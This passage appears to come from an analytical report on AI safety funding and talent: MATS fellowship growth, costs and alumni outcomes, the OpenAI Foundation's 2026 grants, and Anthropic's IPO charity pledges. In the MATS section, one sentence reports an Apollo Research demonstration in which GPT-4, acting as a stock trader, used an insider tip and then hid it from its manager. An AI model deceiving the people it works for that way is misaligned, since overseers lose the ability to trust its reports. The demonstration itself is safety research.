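| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 | 5 | – | – |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Winter 2024–25 | About 80 planned | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

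MATS grew mainly by recruiting mentors. Between summer 2022 and summer 2026, the number of fellows roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentors rose 14-fold. By 2025 it had about 20 staff. In 2026 it also moved from two cohorts a year to three, opening applications for its first autumn programme (MATS, 2026).

Demand for places at MATS grew faster than the number of places. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026. MATS accepted about 5% of the 2026 applicants, compared with 33% in summer 2022.

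Selection on this scale takes a lot of applicants' time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one person records spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application. About 600 people reached the last stage for summer 2026, competing for 120 places. If each of them spent 22 hours, that adds up to more than six working years. Some of that effort was probably wasted. In a review of its own selection, MATS (2026) found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards.

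### What a place costs

Early MATS places were cheap. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists a grant of $1,008,127 for the 31 fellows of summer 2022, or about $32,500 each. For the next cohort of 58, Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* (2022) lists $2,047,268, or about $35,300 each. Other donors may also have funded both cohorts.

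A place now costs much more. MATS offers each fellow in the winter 2027 cohort a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, along with housing, food and travel. Many fellows stay on for a six-month extension, which costs $15,680 a month in stipend, housing and computing. A fellow who does both costs at least $137,000, excluding MATS's staff costs.

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash gifts of about $6.2 million in 2024 and $20.9 million in 2025. Dividing the 2025 total by the roughly 180 fellows in that year's two cohorts gives $117,000 per fellow. This is only a rough guide to the cost of each fellow, because three-quarters of the money arrived in July and September, and much of it probably paid for work in 2026. About 96% of the 2025 total came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures.

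Slow payment does not seem to have held MATS back. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) dates an award of $3,382,029 to June 2024. MATS received $3 million of it on 11 June and the rest in November.

### How many alumni stay, and how many would have come anyway

Berger says more than 80% of MATS alumni now work full-time in AI safety. MATS put the share at about 80% in January 2026, but its website now gives 75% for people who took part before 2026. The newer figure includes more people who finished recently and may still be looking for work.

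*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) is an older survey, but it has the clearest response rate: 46% of alumni from the first four cohorts replied, or 72 people out of roughly 157. Of these, 78%, or about 56 people, were working on alignment, either for an organisation or independently. The true share of all alumni was therefore between 36%, if no non-respondents worked on alignment, and 90%, if all of them did. It is probably nearer the top of that range, since people in a small field can easily keep track of one another, but the survey alone can't show this.

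A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies, from perhaps a quarter of all alumni. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound.

Even a perfect count would not show how many of these people owe their careers to MATS. The programme takes about one applicant in 20, largely for research ability, and many of those it accepts were already trying to enter the field. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have attended without any stipend. One alumnus thought MATS had got them their present position more than six months sooner, a real gain but much smaller than a whole career. BlueDot's figures show the same problem. Of 342 people who took one of its courses, 105 moved into full-time AI safety work, but 85 of those had already planned to.

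When the 2025 respondents said how MATS had helped them, they most often mentioned better research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). New skills add to what the field can do, whereas a stronger CV may only help a fellow win a job that another good candidate would have taken. A stronger CV adds more when the employer would otherwise have left the job empty, and many AI safety employers are selective enough to do that.

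MATS could get a much better estimate of its effect by comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, as Parker Whitfill suggested for the Future Fund. Its waiting list held about 63 people in summer 2026. They were probably much like the last people admitted, because information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Since some people on the waiting list will join another fellowship, the comparison would show what MATS adds beyond the alternatives, which is what a donor needs to know.

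### From application to independent work

Marius Hobbhahn was in MATS's winter 2022–23 cohort. Applications closed on 24 October 2022, online training began on 7 November, and the research phase in Berkeley ran from 3 January to 24 February, according to MATS's notice at the time. He later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and launched in May 2023. In November 2023, about 13 months after the application deadline, Apollo published a demonstration in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, used an insider tip and then hid this from its manager.

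Hobbhahn was unusually well prepared. MATS notes that he had already done a PhD in machine learning and worked on alignment independently. He had done most of his training before the money arrived, as had the laboratories that Fast Grants paid.

The calendar below is for someone who applied to the winter 2027 cohort. The dates up to the start of the programme come from MATS, and the later ones are estimates.

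| Months since deadline | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 September 2026 | Applications close |
| 2 | Early to mid-November | MATS sends offers |
| 4½ | 19 January 2027 | The programme starts |
| 7 | April | The fellow presents a first, supervised project |
| 10 | July | The fellow starts a job, after a three-month search, or is halfway through an extension |
| 13 | October | First substantial independent result |

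The total is again about 13 months, but it could easily be longer, because a second six-month extension is possible and many papers take more than three months. The total also leaves out failed attempts. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before.

### How much of this money could shorten

Extra money can reduce the wait for a cohort to open. Someone who decides to apply on a random day waits an average of three months for the next deadline if there are two cohorts a year, and two months if there are three.

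MATS could also speed up selection, which has slowed as the programme has grown. Hobbhahn's cohort started research ten weeks after the deadline, while the winter 2027 cohort will wait 19 weeks. MATS could hire more reviewers or drop tests that don't predict performance. But mentors still have to read applications and interview people, and the two months between offer and start are hard to cut much because fellows need time to leave jobs and get visas.

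The research phase is already short. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, and some of them wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. But the interviews suggested that three months is often too short to tell who can work without close supervision. A shorter programme would also produce less research, and might make employers more cautious about hiring its graduates.

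In total, more money might save two or three of the 13 months, but it could do much more to increase the number of people trained. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS expected to have about 80 places. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 took part. With more staff, housing and stipends, MATS could have accepted more mentors, although it presumably turned down those it thought weakest.

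Paid staff can also relieve mentors, but only a little. MATS employs research managers, who help fellows plan their projects and deal with obstacles. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, the median mentor told MATS that this support had let them get 10% more done and saved them four productive hours. Mentors spend at least an hour a week with each fellow, and nobody else can replace their judgement about which experiments are worth running.

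### How quickly a new organisation can grow

About 10% of MATS alumni have helped to found an organisation or research team. Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo, says in a MATS advertisement that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He is better placed than anyone to judge this, but an advertisement is unlikely to quote a founder who disagrees.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates how many people worked at each AI safety group in September 2025. The author found the groups partly with an AI search tool and estimated staff numbers from the groups' websites, so small differences between the estimates mean little.

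| Group | Work | Founded | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (technical staff) | Government testing of AI models | 2023 | 50 |
| METR | Measuring what models can do | 2023 | 31 |
| Goodfire | Studying the inner workings of models | 2024 | 29 |
| Apollo Research | Testing for deceptive behaviour | 2023 | 19 |
| LawZero | Technical safety research | 2025 | 10 |
| Geodesic | Monitoring models' written reasoning | 2025 | 4 |

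Apollo and METR therefore each added roughly 7 to 15 people a year. METR had a head start because it began as a team that was already testing models at another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Jacob Tsimerman's plan for at least 30 mathematicians by September 2027 is very ambitious by comparison, because it would mean doing in about a year what took METR more than two.

Teichman's interviews suggest that a shortage of supervisors most often limits growth. For example, a group with four senior researchers who can each guide three juniors can use 12 juniors well. A donor who pays for ten more will get little from them until the group finds another three or four senior people. Groups in this position try to hire only people who need almost no guidance, so juniors struggle to get the experience that would make them senior. Internal headcount rules held back a few of the larger organisations,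 even though they had people free to supervise.

Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, thinks the field has been too cautious. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) he complains that funders sometimes deliberately slowed young organisations, partly because they feared lowering the field's quality, while the leading AI companies doubled or tripled in size each year. He argues that if standards slip, funders and selective programmes can still reject weak applicants. Kidd acknowledges that he has an interest as a founder, and says many of his points lack firm evidence.

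One reply to *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that inexperienced founders are likely to build mediocre organisations, because founders must constantly make hard judgements with no mentor to defer to and little feedback when they are wrong. Ratings by MATS mentors fit this objection. At the end of the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors judged that 77% of the fellows they rated could write a paper for a top conference, but that only 16% could found a research organisation. MATS has since added a track for people who want to start or build organisations.

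One prominent critic thinks the typical MATS fellow has become worse with each recent cohort and often can't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. MATS's leaders disagree and say technical ability has risen. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, from summer 2024 to early 2026, which is evidence against a general decline. But many mentors mainly want good experimenters, so their ratings may not reflect a loss of the broader understanding the critic cares about.

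### The size of the field and the jobs it can't fill

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical work, and the rest worked in areas such as policy and advocacy. The number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year, doubling roughly every 3.6 years.

These figures probably understate the total. They cover people at organisations known for AI safety, and commenters pointed out that the figures miss many academics and Chinese institutes. But they include some staff who spend only part of their time on safety.

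The estimate is still useful for comparing jobs with graduates. Growth of 21% would create about 130 technical jobs a year. By one estimate, research fellowships across the field will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Some of them will go back to a PhD, take a second fellowship or join a group the count missed. The new money in 2026 will also create more jobs than the old trend implies. But the gap is so large that a shortage of newcomers can't be limiting the field.

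Nobody seems to publish how long AI safety jobs stay open, so the evidence on hard-to-fill roles comes from interviews. Technical groups most want senior researchers who can set direction and supervise others. Policy groups want people with both technical knowledge and experience working in government. Several organisations have struggled to find experienced heads of operations, and a group without one may have to delay hiring researchers.

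Some experienced people do want these jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and operations. They described entering AI safety as the hardest career change they had made. Most fellowships select for research skill, so they offer little to an experienced manager. A programme for experienced professionals might be a better use of new money than another one for recent graduates, because the professionals could supervise others much sooner.

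### Whether training is too slow for short timelines

Someone who expects AI to overtake human researchers in 2027 has a simple argument against training. A fellow who applied in September 2026 will do independent work for only a few months before then, if at all. The skills may also lose value quickly. Employers told Teichman that within two to five years they expect to need fewer juniors to carry out experiments, because AI will do more of that work. They expect research judgement to matter more, which takes the longest to teach.

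Supporters reply that a training programme starts to produce useful work within months, because fellows do research during it. MATS counts 215 publications over four years. Some alumni, including Hobbhahn, have returned to teach, so one cohort can provide mentors for later ones.

Anthropic's fellowship suggests that a programme can also shorten the search for a job. Fellows spend about four months on projects with the company's researchers, and *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* reports that more than 40% of the first cohort then joined Anthropic full-time. An employer that has watched someone work for four months has less need for a long hiring process. Anthropic has since taken more than 200 fellows, over 65% of whom have published work from the programme. But philanthropists get less from this model, because it sends many of the best graduates to a company that can already afford to hire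 them.

The disagreement depends largely on how soon transformative AI arrives. If it is two years away, a new fellow with a lead time of 13 months contributes 11 months of independent work, while an experienced researcher who can start in six months contributes 18. If it is five years away, the figures are 47 and 54 months, so the delay matters much less. The experienced researcher looks better in both cases, but often has to leave another safety group to take the job, which reduces the gain to the field.

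Money also takes effect sooner through an existing programme than a new one. A donor who acts in December 2026 might still be able to add places to MATS's summer 2027 cohort, and could expect independent work from those fellows in early 2028. MATS needed nearly two years to train its first 157 people, and Anthropic, with ample money and its own mentors, took about as long to reach 200. A new programme that started now and grew as fast would pass 150 fellows around the end of 2028.

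## The OpenAI Foundation's first year of large grants

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, tried to grow much faster than MATS. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024, and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year. By early December it had reportedly approved that much, but it had paid only part of the money. Most of the grants it has announced are for health, jobs and community groups, not for reducing severe risks from AI.

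### From one employee to $167 billion

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. After the non-profit moved its operations into a company in 2019, its yearly expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* says the non-profit then "effectively went dormant as a grantmaker". The non-profit's tax return for 2024 lists one employee.

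OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. The foundation also pledged $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", its term for society's ability to withstand the risks of AI, but set no date for spending the money.

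At the end of 2025 the Foundation's holdings were worth $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In November 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at that price, but the Foundation's percentage has probably fallen because the company has sold new shares since the restructuring.

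The $1 billion is only 0.6% of what the Foundation held at the end of 2025. The Foundation doesn't seem to be subject to the 5% minimum annual payout for private foundations, because it filed its 2024 return on a form that they do not use. If the minimum did apply, it would come to more than $8 billion a year. The Foundation's wealth is also hard to spend, because nearly all of it is a stake in one company that is not expected to go public until 2027.

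### What the Foundation announced, and when

The first grants came from $50 million that OpenAI promised in July 2025, before the restructuring. A temporary advisory board had recommended giving the non-profit much more money and consulting communities affected by AI. OpenAI opened the People-First AI Fund in September, and nearly 3,000 organisations applied. On 3 December the Foundation announced grants totalling $40.5 million to 208 of them, for work such as training young people for technology jobs and supporting veterans' mental health (Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025)). Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called this "an embarrassingly small amount" for a funder with such resources, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

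The Foundation made a much larger pledge on 24 March 2026. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) describes it as at least $1 billion over the next year, for health research and for softening AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. The table lists the main sums the Foundation has announced since then.

| 2026 | Purpose | Amount | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
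| April | Alzheimer's research | $100 million | Announced as grants |
| May | Jobs and the economy | $250 million | Pledged, with no recipients named |
| June | AI resilience | Over $130 million | Not yet final, with no recipients named |
| June | Health and journalism groups | $9.5 million | Committed |
| August | Common Health Coalition | $100 million | Committed |
| September | Public data for medical research | Over $125 million | Committed |
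| 1 October | 163 community groups | $50 million | Committed |

Some of the money called "grants" may not have been awarded yet. In late June, Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) still described the $100 million for Alzheimer's research as forthcoming.

In September OpenAI, the company, promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports. This is separate from the Foundation's $1 billion and is not counted in its total.

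### How much it has committed and paid

As of the latest news reports, on 4 December, the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The eight months cover nearly all the time since the March promise. These figures come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news item that draws on a New York Times story. The New York Times had obtained a new tax filing, but it covers 2025, so the 2026 figures probably came from the Foundation itself.

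In August the OpenAI Foundation wrote that it was "well on [its] way" to the $1 billion, but it didn't say how much it had committed or paid.

If the December figures are right and "invest" means "commit", the Foundation has kept its promise more than three months early. If "invest" means "pay", the Foundation still has several hundred million dollars to send by late March 2027. Recipients have presumably spent much less than they have received, since many of the grants are only a few months old.

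The OpenAI Foundation paid its first round of grants quickly. It planned to send all $40.5 million by the end of December 2025, within four weeks of announcing the awards (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Foundation to Disburse $40.5 Million in Grants to Nonprofits*). The 2025 filing lists about $41 million in grants for the year, which is consistent with that plan.

### The share for severe AI risk

The sums in the table total about $765 million. Health accounts for $325 million, or 43%, including the Common Health Coalition, which the Foundation funds through its civil society programme. Jobs account for 33% and AI resilience for 17%. The rest went to the two smaller rounds of grants for non-profits.

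Only some of the resilience money is for severe risks. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who heads the programme, lists four areas in *Resilience in the age of AI*: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on critical systems, human control of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The first three could involve a catastrophe, but the fourth mostly does not. He doesn't say how the $130 million is divided among them. An equal split would give about $98 million to the first three, including about $33 million for human control of AI models, but the actual split could be very different.

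The Foundation may have approved more for resilience than it has announced. Of the $1 billion, at least $385 million went to health and to the smaller rounds for non-profits. That leaves at most $615 million for resilience, or $365 million if the jobs programme has awarded its whole $250 million. Some of the money not accounted for probably went elsewhere, for instance to AI forecasts for smallholder farmers, which the Foundation announced in September.

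Estimates of AI safety funding should count roughly $130 million from the Foundation, rather than $1 billion, until it names more recipients. Coefficient Giving committed more than twice that $130 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone.

### How it moved so much money

The Foundation hired programme heads before an executive director. It began looking for a director in March and had not named one by late June. The Foundation recruited Jacob Trefethen, who had directed more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, to lead life sciences. His programme announced its first $100 million in April, weeks after the Foundation made its promise. That would have been very hard for someone who still had to learn which researchers were good. The hire moved an experienced grantmaker from one funder to another, but AI safety lost little because he had worked on health.

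The Foundation also gave large sums to single partners. In August it committed $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, an alliance of health organisations. This was twice what all 163 community groups received in October. Makanju writes in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* that the coalition will use AI to help get proven treatments to patients. Its first goal is to double hepatitis C cure rates in four states by working with health departments, hospitals and local groups. The Foundation committed the money in one decision, but the coalition still has to organise most of the work. Some journalism grants work in a similar way. One went to the Colorado News Collaborative, which connects 200 local news organisations.

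The Foundation used open calls to fund smaller groups. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* gives 15 June as the opening date for the 2026 call, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) named the winners on 1 October, 108 days later. That is fairly quick for a call of this size, and about half the length of a main round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The second call was no quicker than the first. The 2025 call opened in September and produced awards on 3 December, so it took about three months at most. By 2026 the Foundation had more staff and made fewer grants, but the grants were larger, averaging about $307,000 compared with $195,000 in 2025. Most of the winners were new to the fund, so the staff couldn't simply renew old grants.

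These grants are unrestricted, so recipients can spend them on any part of their charitable work, including staff they already employ. The Foundation does not have to negotiate a separate budget for each project. As with Fast Grants, the money went to organisations that already had staff, premises and a payroll.

In August the Foundation still described its team as small and advertised more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations. Another was a chief of staff, paid $244,000 to $336,000, who would help the resilience team "move dramatically faster". *Chief of Staff, AI Resilience* originally listed the job as office-based, with a deadline of 28 August. A later version moved the deadline to 30 September and allowed some work from home, which suggests that the first advertisement had not produced the right person.

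The resilience team has also looked for someone to buy or rent computing power for its projects. Computing power can be quicker to obtain than a team of researchers. That person would also arrange access to OpenAI's models, so some of the Foundation's money could go back to the company it controls.

### Whether the easiest grants came first

A new funder under pressure to spend can start with whatever is easiest to fund. The order of the OpenAI Foundation's grants partly fits this pattern. The Foundation first funded community groups with existing staff, then medical research at universities and non-profits. The resilience grants were still unfinished in June, when Zaremba wrote that the Foundation would share details soon. At the start of October, the Foundation's home page still linked to his June essay as the latest news on resilience, while its life sciences link led to the grants announced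 in September.

That is weak evidence of delay, because a funder may have good reasons not to publicize some grants. For example, publishing the details of a project on pathogens or cyberdefence could help an attacker.

The order has other possible explanations too. The community grants came first because OpenAI had promised them in July 2025, before the Foundation existed in its present form. The head of life sciences had long experience of making grants, whereas Zaremba had spent his career at OpenAI building AI. Some of the health projects are also hard. CTD Commons, for example, will try to obtain and publish regulatory documents from failed drug programmes, and does not yet know whether it can get them.

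The jobs programme is a more doubtful counterexample. The Foundation announced $250 million for it in May, but expected to reveal the first initiatives only later in the year and planned to run some of them itself (NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*). This work was hard to fund, and it received the largest single sum. But a funder can announce a budget before it has found anything to spend it on, so the May announcement is weak evidence of how soon the work will start.

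The easiest-first explanation therefore accounts for some of the pattern, as do old promises and the experience of the people in charge. Comparing how long resilience and health applicants wait would help to separate these causes.

### The Foundation's reasons for its choices

The Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity, which is a much broader goal than preventing a catastrophe. Makanju, who runs the civil society programme, argues that helping people with today's problems is as important as preparing for later ones. She points out that local service organisations have usually been among the last to benefit from new technology.

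*Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) applies a standard economic argument to medical data. Many researchers would benefit from a shared dataset, but no single institution gains enough to pay for it. Mahajan and Trefethen also expect many advances against disease to require new observations as well as better AI, and new observations cost money to collect.

Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He now considers alignment critical but only one part of the work. AI companies already invest substantially in the safety of their models, so he wants the Foundation to support independent testing, public infrastructure and alignment research that is useful to the whole field. In cybersecurity, he plans to help organisations that can't afford their own defences.

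These reasons for each programme are sensible, but they do not explain why health has received two and a half times as much as resilience in the announcements so far. Zaremba chose his four areas partly for their "immediate impact", which tends to favour work that is ready to start. He also argues that society has only years to prepare for AI, whereas it had decades for electricity. If he is right, the resilience programme has the strongest claim to the first large grants.

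### What spending faster would involve

*$1 billion is not enough*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, criticises the total rather than the order of spending. It argues that a charity that expects superintelligence soon should plan to spend everything quickly. Its author would accept $25 billion within two years as proof that the Foundation was doing its job. At the pace of the past eight months, about $1.5 billion a year, reaching $25 billion would take nearly 17 years, even if every grant counted towards the pledge.

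The Foundation would need $12.5 billion in cash each year to meet that demand. OpenAI raised $15 billion from investors in November, after hoping for as much as $30 billion, so a large sale of shares by the Foundation then might have taken money the company wanted. In March the company raised $122 billion, and investors could probably have bought the Foundation's shares too. A sale should also become easier once the company has listed and any lock-up has ended.

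Such a sale would need the approval of the Foundation's directors. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company, nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. Directors who have to raise money for the company have a reason to delay selling the Foundation's shares, although there is no public evidence that they have done so.

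Grantmakers would be scarce too. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving might move $10 million to $100 million in a year, so moving $12.5 billion a year would require 125 to 1,250 of them. Hazell estimated that the whole AI safety field had 30 to 60. The Foundation could use fewer grantmakers by making very large grants to established health organisations, but it could not do this in AI safety, where few groups are large and some may refuse money tied to an AI developer. Pressure to spend the $25 billion within two years would therefore push even more of it towards health. For someone mainly worried about severe AI risk, a published budget and deadline for the resilience programme would be more useful than a larger total.

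## Anthropic's public offering and the shares pledged to charity

Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, which has not yet listed. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, after selling 980 million shares at $83 each. By then its founders, its staff and the company itself had promised shares worth about $250 billion at the offer price to charity or the public benefit. Hardly any of that has reached a working charity yet. The funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected to give less than 1% as much to AI safety in 2026.

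### Who has promised what

The table shows the value of each pool of shares at the offer price. The employee and matching figures are estimates by the technology news site TechCrunch, as summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

| Pool | Shares | Value at $83 | How firm the promise is | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | About 1.36 billion | $112 billion | Revocable | Some by May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
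| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | $20 billion | Depends on employees keeping their word | A few now, most in spring 2027 |
| Company match | Over 550 million | $46 billion | Anthropic has reserved the shares | Presumably when employees give |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | A company owned by Anthropic holds the shares | No timetable |

The seven founders have each pledged 80% of their shares. Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the amounts, dates and recipients are undecided. The $112 billion figure is consistent with the founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which total about 1.7 billion shares. At $83 a share, 80% of them would be worth $113 billion.

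Anthropic's founders have little reason to fear losing control of the company if they give away shares, a fear that often leads founders to keep theirs. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A founder keeps a say in how those votes are cast by retaining 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the offering.

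About half of the staff take part in the donation scheme. The company adds three shares for each share donated by a longer-serving employee and one for each share donated by a newer employee. UA.News reports TechCrunch estimates of $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matching shares, based on a share price of about $95. If those estimates are right, the company adds an average of 2.3 shares for each one pledged, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the three-to-one match.

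Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) sets up the company's own fund as a limited company that Anthropic wholly owns, so that the fund can pay individuals as well as charities. The 5% minimum payout for private foundations doesn't apply to it. Anthropic called the shares "committed", but by the definitions used for the other cases they are only pledged, because Anthropic hasn't named a recipient and still owns the company that holds them.

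Anthropic's board can also add 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reports is the offer price. The first addition could come at $124.50 a share. If the board approved it, the fund would be worth about $148 billion, more than double its value at the $83 offer price.

Some smaller donations have begun. Canelakes lists $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area non-profits, of which the first $500,000 has gone to a food bank and other local groups. Anthropic has also promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at non-profits. None of this money is mainly for preventing an AI catastrophe.

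### A lock-up that ends in stages

Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists 23 dates from the prospectus when shares held by different groups are released for sale, from the first day of trading to late 2027. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* gives a simpler rule for employees, who could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. Those are probably the results for the end of 2026, due early in 2027.

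That leaves 55%, which is consistent with an Associated Press report carried by KSL that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The next big release comes shortly after the first-quarter 2027 results or on 17 May, 180 days after the date of the final prospectus, whichever is earlier.

After the two early opportunities to sell, employees must use a "10b5-1 plan", in which they set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American regulators require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. Someone who made a plan on 17 May might have to wait until mid-July to sell. Giving the shares to a donor-advised fund (DAF) could be quicker, since the fund would sell them, but only if Anthropic's rule doesn't cover gifts.

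The founders have to wait longer, until shortly after the third-quarter results or 18 November 2027 at the latest, but they may transfer up to 29% of their holdings starting with the spring release. Those shares are worth about $41 billion at the offer price, more than a third of everything the founders have pledged. At least one founder apparently plans to give sooner. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a co-founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children, KSL reports.

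### From listing to a first result

The engineer with $10 million in shares from the first example could now face the following calendar, assuming the engineer qualifies for the 3-for-1 match and the share price stays flat. The intervals after May 2027 are the same as in that example.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic lists, and the engineer may sell $1 million in shares | Reported |
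| February 2027 | Annual results free another $3.5 million | Percentage reported, month assumed |
| 17 May 2027 | The remaining $5.5 million becomes free, and the engineer gives all $10 million to a DAF | Latest date reported; full release and single gift assumed |
| June 2027 | Anthropic adds $30 million in matching shares, and the DAF starts selling | Ratio reported, timing assumed |
| September 2027 | The DAF awards $3 million to a new research group | Assumed |
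| October 2027 | The group receives its first instalment | Assumed |
| January 2028 | Two researchers start work | Assumed |
| May 2028 | The group produces its first useful result | Assumed |

The engineer could first give the $1 million available at listing to an established group that had already chosen a candidate. If the group received the money in December, that person might start in March 2027, ten months before the new group's first researchers. The match could raise the sum to $4 million if Anthropic transferred its shares that early.

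Recipients can also prepare during the lock-up. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, needs its recipients to have mobile phones. According to KSL, it has raised investment this year to build a supply chain for many more phones. An AI safety group could interview candidates and agree on a budget with a donor before May. It should not ask anyone to resign from their current job yet, given what happened in 2022 to people who relied on grants that had not been paid.

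### What a falling or rising share price changes

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their third session at $87.64. Over those three days, the combined value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match fell from $183 billion to $144 billion. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were trading about 45% above the offer price. That is roughly $120 a share, which would make the same shares worth $197 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes that total by about $1.6 billion.

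Many other shareholders will also be free to sell when donors are. Up to 3 billion shares may become available at the spring release, three times as many as Anthropic and its shareholders sold in the offering, though many holders will keep theirs. Michael Kramer, a market strategist quoted in Financial Express, points to the chipmaker Cerebras, whose shares fell in September as its own lock-up unwound. Cerebras is only one company, but its experience gives donors who have promised a fixed number of dollars a reason to sell early.

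### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

The best-known forecast of how AI fortunes will affect charity comes from a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at Stripe. She estimated that these fortunes could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy across all causes, equal to about 6% of the $617 billion Americans gave in 2025.

Her $37 billion is a tenth of the roughly $370 billion she estimated in philanthropic assets. That total no longer looks too high, because Anthropic's pools (about $250 billion at the offer price) and the OpenAI Foundation's holdings ($167 billion at the end of 2025) alone come to more than $400 billion.

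How quickly the money will be spent is much more doubtful. The OpenAI Foundation has been approving grants at about $1.5 billion a year, less than 1% of its holdings. If all $370 billion moved at that pace, charities would receive about $3.3 billion a year. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have given away their whole fortunes, although he expects AI's dangers and promise to make these donors act more urgently than earlier ones. At Coefficient Giving's rates, giving away an extra $37 billion a year would also require 370 to 3,700 more grantmakers.

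David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, expects Anthropic's donors to keep their promises eventually, but he says very rich people tend to give little at first because they are busy and have too many options. Adam Nash is more optimistic and says people in AI are already giving. He runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, so he sees some of the giving first-hand but also has an interest in encouraging it.

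The lock-up makes $37 billion very unlikely for 2027. Most of the employees' shares will be free of it for only about half the year, and most of the founders' shares for only a few weeks. Ransohoff's figure is more believable as what donors intend to give around 2029 or 2030, which is a long wait for anyone who expects advanced AI soon.

### How much could go to AI risk

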